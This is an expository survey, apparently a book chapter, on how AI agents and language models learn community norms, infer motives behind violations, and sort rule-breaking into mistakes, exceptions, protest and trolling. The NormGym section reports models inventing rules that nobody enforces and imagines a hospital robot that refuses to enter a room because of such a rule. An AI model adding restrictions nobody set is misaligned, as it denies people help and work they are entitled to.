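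They also tested whether norms would outlast the agents that followed them. When each of the six agents died, a new one that knew none of the norms replaced it. A prohibition on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations were lost even when they lived for 600. One reason is that a young agent can learn a general prohibition by watching any other agent, while a young cleaner can learn a cleaner's duties from only one. Another is that agents in this experiment chose again every ten steps which uncertain norms to follow, so they sometimes abandoned a duty halfway through.

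In the final experiment, three learners started together with no experienced agent to copy. They still converged on shared norms, although many were pointless, such as not moving while facing east. Each agent tried out norms it thought might exist, and the others took its behaviour as evidence for those norms.

### Why pointless norms matter

Pointless norms are common in human societies too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule "silly" if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else. Dress codes are silly rules in this sense, however much they mean to the people who follow them, whereas speed limits are important rules because obeying them makes other road users safer.

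The main example comes from studies of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke every part over a fire, including the feathers, and use only dark feathers. Most of this does not seem to make the arrows work better, and the men shoot most of their game with shotguns anyway. But when one man made his arrows too long and used bright feathers, the others mocked him, and he was the only man who did not socialise with the rest of the village. A machine that learned arrow-making by keeping only the useful steps would make good arrows but break Awá norms.

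Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules help a group's members see whether their norms still have support. In their computer model, would-be violators comply only if a bystander is the type who punishes, and members stay in the group only while they believe there are enough punishers. Serious violations may be too rare for members to check this belief often. Silly rules give them many more chances to check, and nobody suffers if a silly rule isn't enforced.

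In simulations with 100 agents per group, groups with many silly rules that put little burden on members kept more of them after a false alarm that too few punishers were left. When there really were too few, these groups broke up sooner, which was better for their members. But groups with many silly rules quickly collapsed if showing a willingness to punish was too burdensome. The simulations establish that silly rules could help a group, but they don't establish that such rules arose among the Awá or anyone else for this reason. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extended the idea to agents that learn by trial and error.

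Arbitrary norms are also useful to experimenters. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about queues and littering, so a model that behaves well in a queue may only be drawing on that text. If a community enforces a norm that nobody has written about, a newcomer can learn it only from the community.

### A hidden rule for joining a debate

Normative competence is the ability to work out from interaction which norms a community enforces, and to follow them. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested it in language models by making a newcomer discover a hidden norm to join a debate. Three models answer difficult multiple-choice questions, read each other's reasoning and revise their answers over several rounds. Two of them know the norm and always follow it. They share their reasoning with the newcomer only if its last message also followed the norm. Otherwise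 they send "No response", with no hint of what was wrong. The newcomer is a weak model, Google's Gemma 3 4B, and gets more questions right when the others share their reasoning, so it can benefit from learning the norm.

All 48 norms concern the form of a message. Thirty-eight are ordinary writing instructions, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji, staying under 30 words or using the word "true" exactly twice. The other ten involve made-up words, for example requiring a message to begin with "gramblix" or use "drendal" in place of "and". Over 50 questions, the newcomer mostly watches at first, then takes part more and more often.

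With only a record of its last ten debates to learn from, the newcomer answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly and rarely followed the norm. Switching it to a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet, made little difference. However, its instructions were only to look for constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others would not engage, and never mentioned a hidden norm. It may have failed partly because it didn't realise there was anything to look for. The failure is still informative, because a person who kept getting silence might suspect an unwritten rule.

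Wynn and colleagues then gave the newcomer a "normative module", a separate model that rewrites its messages before it sends them. They tried four designs:

- Direct Edit reads past debates and rewrites the message to match how the other agents communicate, without stating any rule.
- Infer + Edit first describes the norm in a sentence or two, then rewrites the message to comply.
- Theory of Mind keeps a record of what the newcomer believes about the norm and what each of the other agents seems to believe, and combines these into one hypothesis.
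- Contrastive compares messages that followed the norm with messages that met with refusal, and looks for the smallest rule that would explain the difference.

All four helped, but unevenly. Direct Edit did best, following the norm in about 61% of rounds on average. The choice of model inside the module mattered as much as the module's design. Infer + Edit followed the norm 63% of the time with Gemma 4 31B, the largest of the three models tested, but only 6% of the time with Qwen3 8B, a small model from Alibaba.

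The modules were best at norms that only required adding something to a message (61%) and worst at those that required an exact count (17%). A model can learn that "true" must appear exactly twice and still miscount, so these scores reflect both learning a norm and carrying it out. Some differences are hard to attribute to either. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit began messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time but with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time when each was the norm. The Contrastive module was also handicapped by its rewriting instructions, which called for plain text with no special characters, although about a third of the norms required a symbol or an emoji.

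### Copying what nobody enforces

In the next experiment, the other agents also had quirks. One might put a star in its messages or keep using the word "side". A careful newcomer could have told these quirks from the norm, because both of the other agents followed the norm and refused to talk to a newcomer only if it broke the norm.

The modules also copied the quirks, and those that followed the norm most often copied quirks most often too. Many copied quirks more often than they followed the norm. In one case, the Theory of Mind module correctly identified the norm, which was to include a lightning bolt, but its description also required a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". The two designs that took refusals into account, Theory of Mind and Contrastive, copied quirks somewhat less than the others.

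This result counts less against Direct Edit because its instructions were to make messages consistent with the "communication patterns" in past debates, and a quirk is a communication pattern. The other three had instructions to find a norm, so their copying is better evidence that the models could not separate norms from habits.

Wynn and colleagues then made it harder to copy everything the other agents did. They limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded quirks, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or setting out at least twelve numbered steps. Both the newcomer and the module were told about the limit. If they had recognized that the sonnet was optional, they could have left it out and kept the norm. Instead, accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for nearly all combinations of module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, which had done best before, both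 fell by more than half.

The researchers conclude that the models kept copying the sonnets and ran out of room. The drop was largest where copying had been most common, which supports this conclusion. But long sonnets also take up much of the debates that the models learn from, which could have made a small norm harder to spot even for a model that was not copying.

### How children copy

Children copy needless actions too, which psychologists call over-imitation. In a typical experiment described by Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018), a child watches someone get a reward by performing one necessary action and one plainly unnecessary one. Most children then do both. If a puppet takes a turn and leaves out the unnecessary action, they often tell it off for making a mistake. They seem to treat the whole sequence as a norm for how the task should be done.

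Wynn and colleagues argue that children are selective about what they copy, and cite a 2016 study in which preschoolers copied needless actions less when copying left them worse off. *Social Learning in the Real-World*, however, found high levels of such over-imitation in children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment, which fits a habit of copying more or less everything. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021) showed 89 preschoolers a task done by either a wrongdoer or someone who had helped the victim. The children copied both equally at first, and preferred to copy the helper only once they knew there was more than one way to do the task.

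One theory is that children copy everything first and drop what they don't need as they gain experience. If this is right, the models resemble children at the first stage but not at the second, even though they had 50 questions in which they could have left out the star to see whether anyone stopped talking to them. However, no one has given children and language models the same task, so the comparison is loose.

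### Stronger models

The newcomer's small size is less of a limitation than it might seem, because a separate model did most of the norm inference. But the models used for that inference were also fairly weak, and norm-following roughly doubled from the smaller ones to Gemma 4 31B.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, tested much stronger models in a simulated café. A newcomer moves among several other agents, with tasks such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The community enforces one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as leaving by the left door or queuing in a zigzag. A red X appears on any agent that breaks the norm. The newcomer knows that violations are penalized, and states its current belief about the norm at every step. After 200 steps, the researchers freeze this belief and test the newcomer in new situations where the shortest route to its goal always breaks the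 norm.

Claude Opus 5 completed the task without any violations in 55.3% of tests in the café, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. Four small models scored between 0% and 3.3%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its score rose to 90.7%, so its main difficulty was discovering the norm. Human participants scored 88.0%, but this figure uses only the best performance on each norm, so it shows that people can solve the task but not how well a typical person would do.

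The models learned mostly from their own violations. They learned less from seeing others penalised and almost nothing from seeing others comply, although others' compliance is the main evidence that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner uses. GPT-5.6 Sol once inferred that agents must not move when within six squares of a member of another group. It kept this rule while other agents made 173 such moves without penalty, and revised it only after it was penalised itself. With the numbers from the taxi example, three such moves would have cut a belief of 0.95 in the rule to about 0.13.

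Most human participants said they relied on watching others, or on a mixture of this and their own mistakes. People can also learn how to enforce norms by watching. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* describes how seeing others punish some violations can change how a person responds to new ones.

Stronger models also seem less prone to copying. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other agents an extra habit that no one enforced, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored 100% on six of the norms. On one of the other two, it inferred rules about queueing and right of way from the pauses and missed the real norm against using the bottom door. This test was easier than Wynn and colleagues' version in that it used only norms the model had already learned perfectly, but harder in that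 every agent had the habit and only the penalties could show that it was optional.

Even the best models inferred too many norms. When Li and colleagues broke Claude Opus 5's final beliefs into separate rules, 43% had no basis in the real norm, and 29% only repeated its instructions about the task. Opus 5 still had the highest score, probably because obeying an imaginary rule in the café often requires no more than a short detour. The consequences would be more serious in a hospital, where a robot that wrongly inferred it must not enter a room might fail to help someone.

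Training a small model to choose permitted actions and to judge those of others helped a little, raising its score on new norms of the same kind from 0% to 13.7%. The model still learned almost nothing from watching other agents.

### From arbitrary norms to moral ones

A model that fails to learn an arbitrary norm, such as saying "gramblix", may still know a great deal about promises. Training exposes language models to the common moral norms, so they rarely have to discover them from scratch. Failure with arbitrary norms is better evidence of how a model would handle local customs, such as how blunt people in a particular office may be or which gifts count as bribes in a particular trade.

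Moral norms also have reasons behind them, which can make them easier to learn. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) argues that an AI system could interpret a rule by considering what the people affected by it would agree to. In its example, a sign reserves a road for emergency vehicles but may no longer apply once the emergency is over. A learner that understands a norm's purpose can work out its scope and some of its exceptions from a few examples. A newcomer could not use the purpose of "drendal" in this way, so Wynn and colleagues' test may underestimate how well models learn norms that make sense.

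In other respects, moral norms are harder to learn. The café marks every violation immediately, publicly and without error, whereas people often hide their wrongdoing, and others may react much later or not at all. Good behaviour is also weak evidence of a moral norm when people have no wish to do otherwise. For example, if a hundred people walk past an unlocked bicycle without taking it, most of them probably did not want it.

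Copying habits along with norms could also do more harm with moral norms than with emojis. Suppose a software agent joins a sales team whose members are honest with customers but rude to the cleaners. If it copies both behaviours, it will pass any test of its honesty, but it will not have learned which of the two its colleagues would defend. It would treat customers as its colleagues do, but not for the same reasons.

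An observer often cannot tell whether someone has complied with a moral norm without knowing what they were trying to do. A false statement, for example, is a lie only if the speaker meant to deceive, whereas an observer can check whether a message contains a lightning bolt without knowing the sender's motive. An agent that learns moral norms by counting compliant and non-compliant acts therefore has to make some judgement about motives before it can count them.

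## Inferring the motive behind a violation

Someone who sees a taxi speeding can often guess why. If it turns towards the hospital, they may suspect an emergency. If it joins a line of honking cars outside the town hall, a protest is more likely. Inverse planning is a method for making such guesses by calculation, working backwards from what someone did to their likely goal.

The cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed inverse planning in 2009 as a model of how people understand each other's actions. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, illustrate it with a woman who walks past a Korean and a Lebanese food truck to reach a Mexican one. An observer can infer that she prefers Mexican food and that she knew the Mexican truck was there.

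### From an act to a motive

The method has four steps:

1. List the goals and beliefs that the agent might have.
2. Work out what an agent with each combination would probably do.
3. Compare these predictions with what the agent did.
4. Raise the probability of the combinations that predicted it well, and lower the others.

Bayes' rule, which the norm learner in the orchard also used, takes care of the last step:

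> P(motive | act) = P(act | motive) × P(motive) / P(act)

P(motive) is the observer's starting belief. P(act | motive) is how likely the act would be if the agent had that motive. P(act) is the sum of P(act | motive) × P(motive) over every motive on the list. Dividing by P(act) makes the new beliefs add up to one.

Suppose an observer has ruled out a mistake and considers three motives for the speeding taxi: haste, an emergency, and a protest against the speed limit. Most speeding is due to haste, so the observer initially assigns a probability of 0.90 to haste and 0.05 to each of the others. The taxi then takes the road to the hospital and switches on its hazard lights.

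| | Haste | Emergency | Protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Probability of taking the hospital road | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Belief after seeing the route | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| Probability of using hazard lights | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Belief after seeing the lights | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

To account for the route, the observer multiplies 0.90 by 0.05 for haste and 0.05 by 0.90 for an emergency. Both products are 0.045, so the two motives are now equally likely. The lights are twelve times as likely in an emergency as in haste, so after accounting for them too, the observer considers an emergency twelve times as likely as haste.

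The result depends on the observer's starting beliefs. If the observer thinks that only one speeding taxi in a thousand is speeding because of an emergency, and adds the probability taken from emergencies to haste, the same evidence leaves the probability of an emergency at 0.15 and haste at 0.65. In a week of drivers' protests, the observer might start with 0.60 for haste, 0.05 for an emergency and 0.35 for a protest, and would end with 0.80 for an emergency and 0.16 for a protest. Two observers can see the same taxi, correctly use the same rule to update their beliefs, and still disagree about whether it deserves a fine. Resolving the disagreement would require finding out how common emergencies are among speeding taxis.

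People's starting beliefs may also depend on whether the agent is a machine. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in which people rated AI systems more favourably than humans in the role of upholding existing moral rules, because they attributed fewer ulterior motives to the AI. If people carry this attitude over to rule-breaking, they will be slower to suspect a selfish motive in a driverless taxi than in a human driver, although they could still suspect the company that runs it.

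### Where rational choice comes in

The probabilities in the table's second and fourth rows are invented. A full model calculates them by assuming that agents tend to choose what serves their goals. For each motive, it works out how valuable every available act would be, and then applies a formula called the softmax rule:

> P(act | motive) = e^(value of the act / τ) / the sum of e^(value / τ) over all available acts

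The number τ, called the temperature, controls how reliably the agent picks the best act. When τ is near zero, the agent almost always picks the best act, and when τ is very high, it chooses more or less at random.

An observer who assumes people are less rational learns less about them from any single act. Suppose there are only two roads and τ is 1. If a driver with a medical emergency has a 0.90 probability of taking the hospital road, that road is worth about 2.2 points more to them than the other. Doubling τ, which means assuming people are less rational, lowers this probability to 0.75 and raises the probability that a hurried or protesting driver takes the hospital road from 0.05 to 0.19. Seeing a driver take that road then raises the probability of an emergency only to 0.17, compared with 0.49 when τ was 1.

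The available alternatives matter too. If roadworks have closed every other road, drivers will pass the hospital whatever their motive, so the route is no evidence of why they are driving.

### Estimating how much someone cares about others

Selfishness comes in degrees, whereas haste and emergency are separate categories. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2026) presents the Utility Bayesian Model, which describes how people estimate motives that vary by degree from repeated choices. In its simplest form, the value an agent places on an option is a weighted sum of its own gain and another person's gain. Each weight lies between −1 and 1, and a negative weight on the other person's gain amounts to spite. The observer holds a probability distribution over all pairs of weights and updates it after each choice using Bayes' rule and the softmax rule.

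The researchers tested this with a game in which one player chooses between two ways of paying both players, and the other player has no say. In one experiment, 83 students watched four computer-controlled characters play and predicted their later choices. The utilitarian character valued both players' gains equally. The selfish one cared only about its own gain, the competitive one wanted to gain and wanted the other player to lose, and the masochistic one wanted to lose.

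A single choice often revealed little about the chooser's motive. When one option gave the chooser four more points and the other player two more, the utilitarian, selfish and competitive characters all took it. An option that reduced the chooser's score by two points and gave the other player four was much more informative, because only the utilitarian and the masochist would take it. An observer learns most about motives from situations in which different motives lead to different choices.

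The Utility Bayesian Model fitted the students' predictions much better than its rivals. Its error score was 5,811, compared with 10,684 for a version that did not update after new choices and 12,058 for one that used only the latest choice. Stanley and colleagues also tried more than 15,000 versions that sorted the characters into a few fixed types, and the best scored about 8,470. The students apparently placed the characters on a scale, even though there were only four types. However, the characters always behaved consistently, which made them easier to learn about than most people.

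In another experiment, 73 students played against each other, taking turns to choose and to predict. This time the best of 526 candidate formulas had seven parameters, including envy (dislike of being behind) and guilt (dislike of being ahead). The researchers then simulated players with known parameter values and tried to recover those values from 60 choices per player. The correlation between true and recovered values was 0.86 for concern for the other player and 0.83 for self-interest, but 0.60 for guilt and below 0.4 for two parameters describing how strongly players reacted to larger amounts. Even in a game with four numbers on the screen, it is easier to detect generosity than to tell whether it comes from kindness or from discomfort about being ahead.

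The students also started out expecting envy to be stronger than guilt in each other, but the players' choices suggested the opposite. A program built to guess motives as people do would have to copy this error, even though that would make its guesses less accurate.

The main limitation here is that nobody in the game could break a rule. Stanley and colleagues left out social norms, reputation and reciprocity to study preferences over outcomes alone. Their results support the method of inference but don't establish that people reason the same way about violations.

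### Relationships as part of the explanation

Chen and colleagues brought the method closer to everyday norms. In the United States, few people would be surprised to see a couple take bites from the same burrito, but two colleagues doing so would look odd. In their model, the value of an action is the pair's desire for the result, minus the effort, minus the discomfort. The discomfort depends on how intimate the pair are:

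> discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Here risk is how much the action exposes people to each other, and γ sets how quickly intimacy reduces discomfort. If the risk is 0.8 and γ is 1, discomfort is 0.08 for a couple with an intimacy of 0.9 and 0.72 for colleagues with an intimacy of 0.1. The colleagues therefore need a stronger reason to share, such as badly wanting the burrito or having no knife to cut it.

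This discomfort resembles the violation cost that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave their agents, except that it changes with the relationship. An observer who knows either the relationship or the desire can infer the other.

Real situations don't come with a list of available actions, so the researchers had a language model, Llama 3.3, propose a few alternatives to what the pair did and rate each action for risk, effort and how well it would achieve the goal. The Bayesian part of the model then did the inference.

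In six experiments, 1,554 adults in the United States read short stories about pairs of people. Half of the stories were about food, and the rest were about things like sharing a sweaty towel or comparing salaries. Participants reported their beliefs about each pair before and after learning what the pair did. They took biting from the same burrito as weaker evidence of intimacy if the pair were very hungry or a knife was hard to get, because each offered another explanation. The model's predictions correlated with the average changes in belief at about 0.99, even for stories the researchers hadn't used to fit it. A version of the model without the discomfort term could not infer relationships at all.

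The correlation of 0.99 between the model and people compares averages over many participants and stories, so the model could still be wrong about how any particular person reasons. The researchers adjusted how the model weighed alternative actions after seeing where the original version went wrong. They tested only American participants and only one feature of relationships, how formal or intimate they are.

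The model also treats each pair as a single planner with shared wishes, so it cannot represent someone who shares reluctantly, such as an employee who gives in to a pushy manager. This would be a serious gap in a system for interpreting violations, because whether a violation occurred can depend on one person's consent.

### Learning a whole value system

Someone's value system, or how much importance they give to each of several values, can explain many of their acts, while a motive explains one. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to learn a value system from behaviour.

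In their example, a driver chooses between a quick route through a congested city centre and a slightly slower motorway that uses much less fuel. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability gives the city route a total of −5.6 and the motorway −5.4, and so takes the motorway. Any driver who weighs efficiency less than about 2.7 times as heavily as sustainability would make the same choice, so someone watching might wrongly conclude that this driver puts the environment first.

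The method first learns what each value means in practice. An expert compares pairs of routes and rates how much better one serves, say, sustainability. A neural network then learns to score routes in agreement with these ratings, which is a form of preference-based reinforcement learning. The next stage, inverse reinforcement learning, estimates how much weight an agent gives each value. The program starts with initial weights, predicts how an agent with those weights would act, and adjusts them until the prediction matches the agent's real behaviour.

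Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on simulated agents. Some were firefighters balancing professionalism, such as waiting for the right equipment, against saving lives no matter what. The program recovered the weights they gave these values to within about 0.002. For drivers on a map of 714 road segments based on Shanghai, it reproduced the routes perfectly but often got the weights wrong. For example, it estimated weights of 0.15 for sustainability, 0.41 for comfort and 0.45 for efficiency for a driver whose true weights were 0, 0.33 and 0.67. Fast roads in the simulation also tended to save fuel, so a driver who cared nothing for the environment drove much like one who cared a little. The learned weights still predicted this driver's preferences correctly in 95% of new comparisons, but they could mislead in a city where fast roads waste fuel.

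A learned value system could improve the observer's starting beliefs in the taxi example. If a driver has shown little interest in saving time on past trips and suddenly speeds, haste becomes a less likely explanation and an emergency a more likely one. An observer without such a record has to rely on what is common among drivers.

So far the evidence comes only from simulations that suit the method. The agents were driven by their values, everyone agreed on what each value meant, and the researchers chose the list of values in advance. When learning the weights, the program also had access to the agents' complete decision rules, while a real observer would see only some of their trips. The framework represents norms only through their consequences, such as the chance of punishment for breaking one, so it cannot represent a driver who obeys the speed limit out of respect for it.

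An observer can infer an agent's beliefs, as well as its values, from its behaviour. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to infer what simulated pedestrians wanted and which of 24 places they believed were open. If a pedestrian has stopped visiting a favourite place, this is evidence that they think it is closed. The network keeps its estimates of desires and beliefs separate, so a user can change one and see which destination the network then predicts. A similar system for traffic could estimate whether a driver would still have sped if they had known the speed limit.

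### What makes motives hard to infer

Several motives can fit the same act, and more evidence doesn't always help. A thousand trips on roads that are both fast and economical would leave the Shanghai driver's values as unclear as ten. Evidence helps when the motives predict different behavior. For instance, an emergency is a reason for a taxi to speed to the hospital but not on the way back, while its owner's objection to the speed limit is a reason to speed both ways. The driver's own explanation can also help, if it is honest.

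People are also not fully rational. A panicking driver may miss the turn to the hospital, and a simple model would count this as evidence against an emergency. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) accounted for such mistakes by modelling agents that plan a little way ahead, act and then plan again. Their program could infer goals even from plans that failed or doubled back. Emotions are harder to handle. *Mathematical Models of Theory of Mind* (2022) points out that they can make people act in ways their beliefs and goals alone would not predict. An angry driver may speed without any further aim, but a program that looks only for aims will wrongly infer one.

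Because human observers have limited reasoning, making a program reason better can make it less accurate at imitating their judgments. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018) describes a robot in a complicated space, where standard inverse planning picked a different goal from the one people tended to infer. A model biased by the predictability of the robot's future plan matched people's inferences better, and the standard model's match got worse as the task became more complex.

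People can also disguise their motives. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) treats acting as choosing movements according to what an audience will infer from them, and a rule-breaker can do the same. In the taxi example, if half of the hurried drivers start using hazard lights to avoid fines, the probability of an emergency given the route and the lights falls from 0.90 to 0.54. An observer who hasn't noticed the trick will still put it at 0.90 and excuse many of the hurried drivers. Evidence that is hard to fake, such as a patient being carried into the hospital, is more reliable.

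Finally, inverse planning cannot find a motive that is missing from its list. Suppose the rich owner, who speeds to show that fines don't matter, drives up and down the same street all night. Haste and emergency might each give this behaviour a probability of 0.001, and protest 0.01. With the original starting beliefs, the program would put the probability that he is in a hurry at 0.62, because the probabilities of the three listed motives must add up to 1, however badly they fit.

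A designer could have the program raise an alarm when every motive on the list makes the behaviour very unlikely. Adding an entry for "something else" is harder, because the program would have to predict what someone with an unknown motive would do. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (2015) describes a more flexible model that generates sequences of intermediate goals on the way to a destination. This could help explain why a taxi stops at a pharmacy before driving to a patient's home, but it would not generate showing off as a motive. A language model might. Chen and colleagues used Llama to propose alternative actions, though not motives.

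### From motive to character

Suppose a program avoids all these errors and correctly concludes that a driver was in a hurry. It still has no information about what the driver thinks of speed limits. One hurried driver may accept the limit and feel guilty about breaking it, while another may consider it a nuisance. A program that infers only their goal won't distinguish between them if they drive the same way.

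A defender of inverse planning could answer that the program can also estimate respect for a norm, by giving each driver an aversion to breaking the limit and inferring its strength along with everything else. This would separate drivers who respect the limit from those who only fear fines.

But an observer could assign the same violation cost to a driver who slows down out of habit as to one who believes that speeding is wrong. To tell them apart, the observer would need to see other behaviour, such as whether they criticise other drivers for speeding or change their minds when shown that a limit is pointless. Inferring what an agent wants is therefore a large part of understanding its moral stance, but only if the model includes attitudes to norms and the observer sees more than the driving.

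Judging character requires more than inferring a motive. Stanley and colleagues suggest that someone's character is what they would do across a range of morally relevant situations, weighted by how much each situation matters and how likely it is to arise. Their model could help predict this behavior, but it doesn't specify which situations matter, so whoever is judging has to decide. Two people could therefore agree on exactly how much a driver values time, safety and the law, and still disagree about whether he is a good person.

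On this view, a single violation is often weak evidence about character. Both careful and reckless drivers would speed with a dying passenger, so doing so hardly distinguishes them. Harmless acts can be more revealing. Nyilasy and colleagues note that people may think badly of someone who wanted to hurt others even if nobody came to harm.

A program can also match people's judgements of character without attributing the same motives. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared five language models from 2024 and 2025 with two groups of people. All of them read about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. They then rated the doctor's motives and character on six-point scales.

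The models' average character ratings for the four versions followed much the same pattern as people's, and correlated at 0.90 or higher with those of the smaller group of 125 people. Their ratings of the doctors' motives differed from that group's. People in the group saw more duty and more hostility in the doctor who reported the fraud than in the one who kept quiet, but no greater wish to help others. All five models rated the wish to help higher for the doctor who reported the fraud, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, and their hostility ratings did not differ consistently between the two doctors.

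People who saw more hostility in the doctor tended to rate the doctor's character lower. This link was weaker in four of the models, perhaps partly because many of the models' ratings were at the top of the scale. That would not explain why the models attributed a wish to help to the doctor where people did not.

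## Telling mistakes, justified exceptions, protest and provocation apart

Even with an estimate of why a driver was speeding, whoever enforces the limit still has to choose between fining the driver, cancelling the fine and reconsidering the limit. Slavkovik and colleagues propose a procedure for making this choice, meant for institutions, the field's term for any program or body that monitors and enforces norms. The procedure relies mainly on the reasons violators give and on how openly they act, so it can handle agents whose inner workings nobody can inspect.

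### Four types of disobedience

The procedure separates unintentional violations from four types of disobedience:

- Direct disobedience: the agent expects to escape notice, or to gain more than the sanction will cost. The taxi with the hurried passenger belongs here.
- Norm exception: the agent has a justification, like the taxi with the dying passenger. Another example is a robot guide dog that disobeys the command "forward" at a green light because a car is running the red one.
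- Civil disobedience: the agent breaks the norm openly in order to change it. In Slavkovik and colleagues' example, a social media platform with an automated moderator bans users who post explicit images, and counts any female nipple as explicit. Activists post such images anyway, because pictures of breastfeeding and breast self-examination are good for public health.
- Trolling: the agent wants people to see the violation, and wants the sanction too. The rich owner who speeds to show that fines don't matter is a troll.

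Four signs distinguish these types from each other and from mistakes:

| | Argument offered | Publicity | Sanction | Change expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintentional violation | Excuse | Indifferent | Avoids it | None |
| Direct disobedience | None | Hides the act | Avoids it | None |
| Norm exception | Justification | Indifferent | Avoids it | The norm should not apply this time |
| Civil disobedience | Explanation | Wants it seen | Accepts it | A different norm |
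| Trolling | None | Wants it seen | Accepts it | A different sanction |

An explanation here is mainly an argument for changing the norm. Someone who disobeys directly may also explain, for example, that they were late, but they can't justify what they did. Protesters and trolls are alike in publicity and sanctions, so an institution has to tell them apart largely by what they say.

The distinctions matter because frequent direct disobedience is a reason for an institution to improve monitoring, while frequent protest is a reason to reconsider the norm.

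### From a record to a response

The institution handles each event in six steps:

1. Record the event. The record covers who did what, when and in what circumstances, along with evidence such as logs, the agent's account of what happened, and any argument it offers.
2. Find the norms broken. The institution works out which norms applied, resolves conflicts between them and lists the ones the agent broke. If there are none, the case ends.
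3. Resolve missing information. If the evidence is inconsistent or the agent's reason is unknown, the institution looks for more. If this changes the facts of the case, it repeats the second step.
4. Check the reasons. An argument passes if it is relevant, fits the agent's account and does not conflict with reliable evidence. If a justification passes and the enforcement policy allows a waiver, the institution cancels or reduces the sanction and records an exception.
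5. Classify the remaining cases. A valid excuse makes the violation unintentional. Civil disobedience requires a public declaration, a valid explanation, an explicit protest and readiness to accept the sanction. Trolling requires a public declaration, no argument at all, and positive signs such as boasting and seeking the sanction. Everything else is direct disobedience.
6. Respond. Direct disobedience leads to a sanction and a check on monitoring. A mistake usually leads to a milder response, and perhaps to clearer information about the norm. Protesters normally receive the sanction, but their protest goes on record for whoever reviews the norms. Trolls receive the sanction and stay out of that record, though their cases can prompt a review of the sanctions.

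Each violation gets exactly one type, and the institution must log any later change to it. The institution also keeps its norms separate from its enforcement policy, so cancelling a fine doesn't erase the violation. A city could therefore count how many taxis speed to hospital each year, even if it never fines them.

### Three speeding cars

The log shows that the hurried taxi broke the limit by driving at 70 km/h in a 50 zone. Its software reports that the passenger was late, which explains the speeding but doesn't justify it. The taxi neither announced the violation nor protested against the limit. The violation is therefore direct disobedience. The owner pays the fine, and the city might consider another speed camera.

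The second taxi has an identical speed log, but its software reports that the passenger had collapsed, and the hospital confirms it. If the city's policy allows waivers for medical emergencies, the speeding counts as a justified exception. There is no fine, and the speed limit stays the same.

The rich owner posts videos of himself speeding, frames his fines and offers no argument, so he is judged to be trolling. He has to pay again, and the city might consider a fine that rises with income.

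This last verdict depends on the owner's silence. If he tells the city that he speeds to show that fines don't matter, the city could record this as an explanation. A troll by definition has no explanation, and the owner isn't protesting either, so his case becomes direct disobedience. If he adds that the city should abolish speed limits, he might even pass for a civil disobedient, because he already breaks the limit openly and accepts the fines. He pays in all three cases, but the city would draw a different conclusion in each, about its cameras, its fines or its speed limit.

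### When breaking a norm serves its purpose

The procedure requires a valid justification, but the enforcement policy determines which justifications are good enough. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, suggest that an agent can decide by comparing how well following a norm and breaking it would serve the values that norms exist to promote, such as safety.

Their main example is the British rule of driving on the left, which promotes safety and progress (getting where one is going). A driver finds a stationary obstacle in the lane while another car approaches on the other side. Each driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which makes 25 combinations. The program works out what each would do to both drivers' progress and safety, and to the safety of pedestrians:

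- If the driver continues or merely slows down, the car hits the obstacle, and the driver loses both safety and progress.
- If the driver stops, only the driver's own progress suffers.
- If the driver changes lane and the other car stops, only the other driver's progress suffers. If the other car continues or slows down, they collide head-on, and both drivers lose safety and progress.
- If the driver mounts the pavement, pedestrians may get hurt.

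Obeying the rule therefore always has some disadvantage for the driver. Most people would still stop and wait, but a driver who cared more about progress than safety might change lane and trust the other car to stop. If no car is approaching, changing lane is better than either stopping or driving on the pavement. The method can be used to decide whether to break a norm and, if so, how best to do it.

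Whether breaking a rule is justified depends largely on how the agent ranks its values. Bench-Capon and Modgil would take rankings from court decisions and from fables and parables, which often show which of two conflicting values a society prefers. They advise against using machine learning to extract norms from large sets of cases, because it tends to find the rules and miss the exceptions. More than one ranking may be acceptable, but their paper *When and How to Violate Norms* cites the condition that an agent must not put its own minor values above more important values of others.

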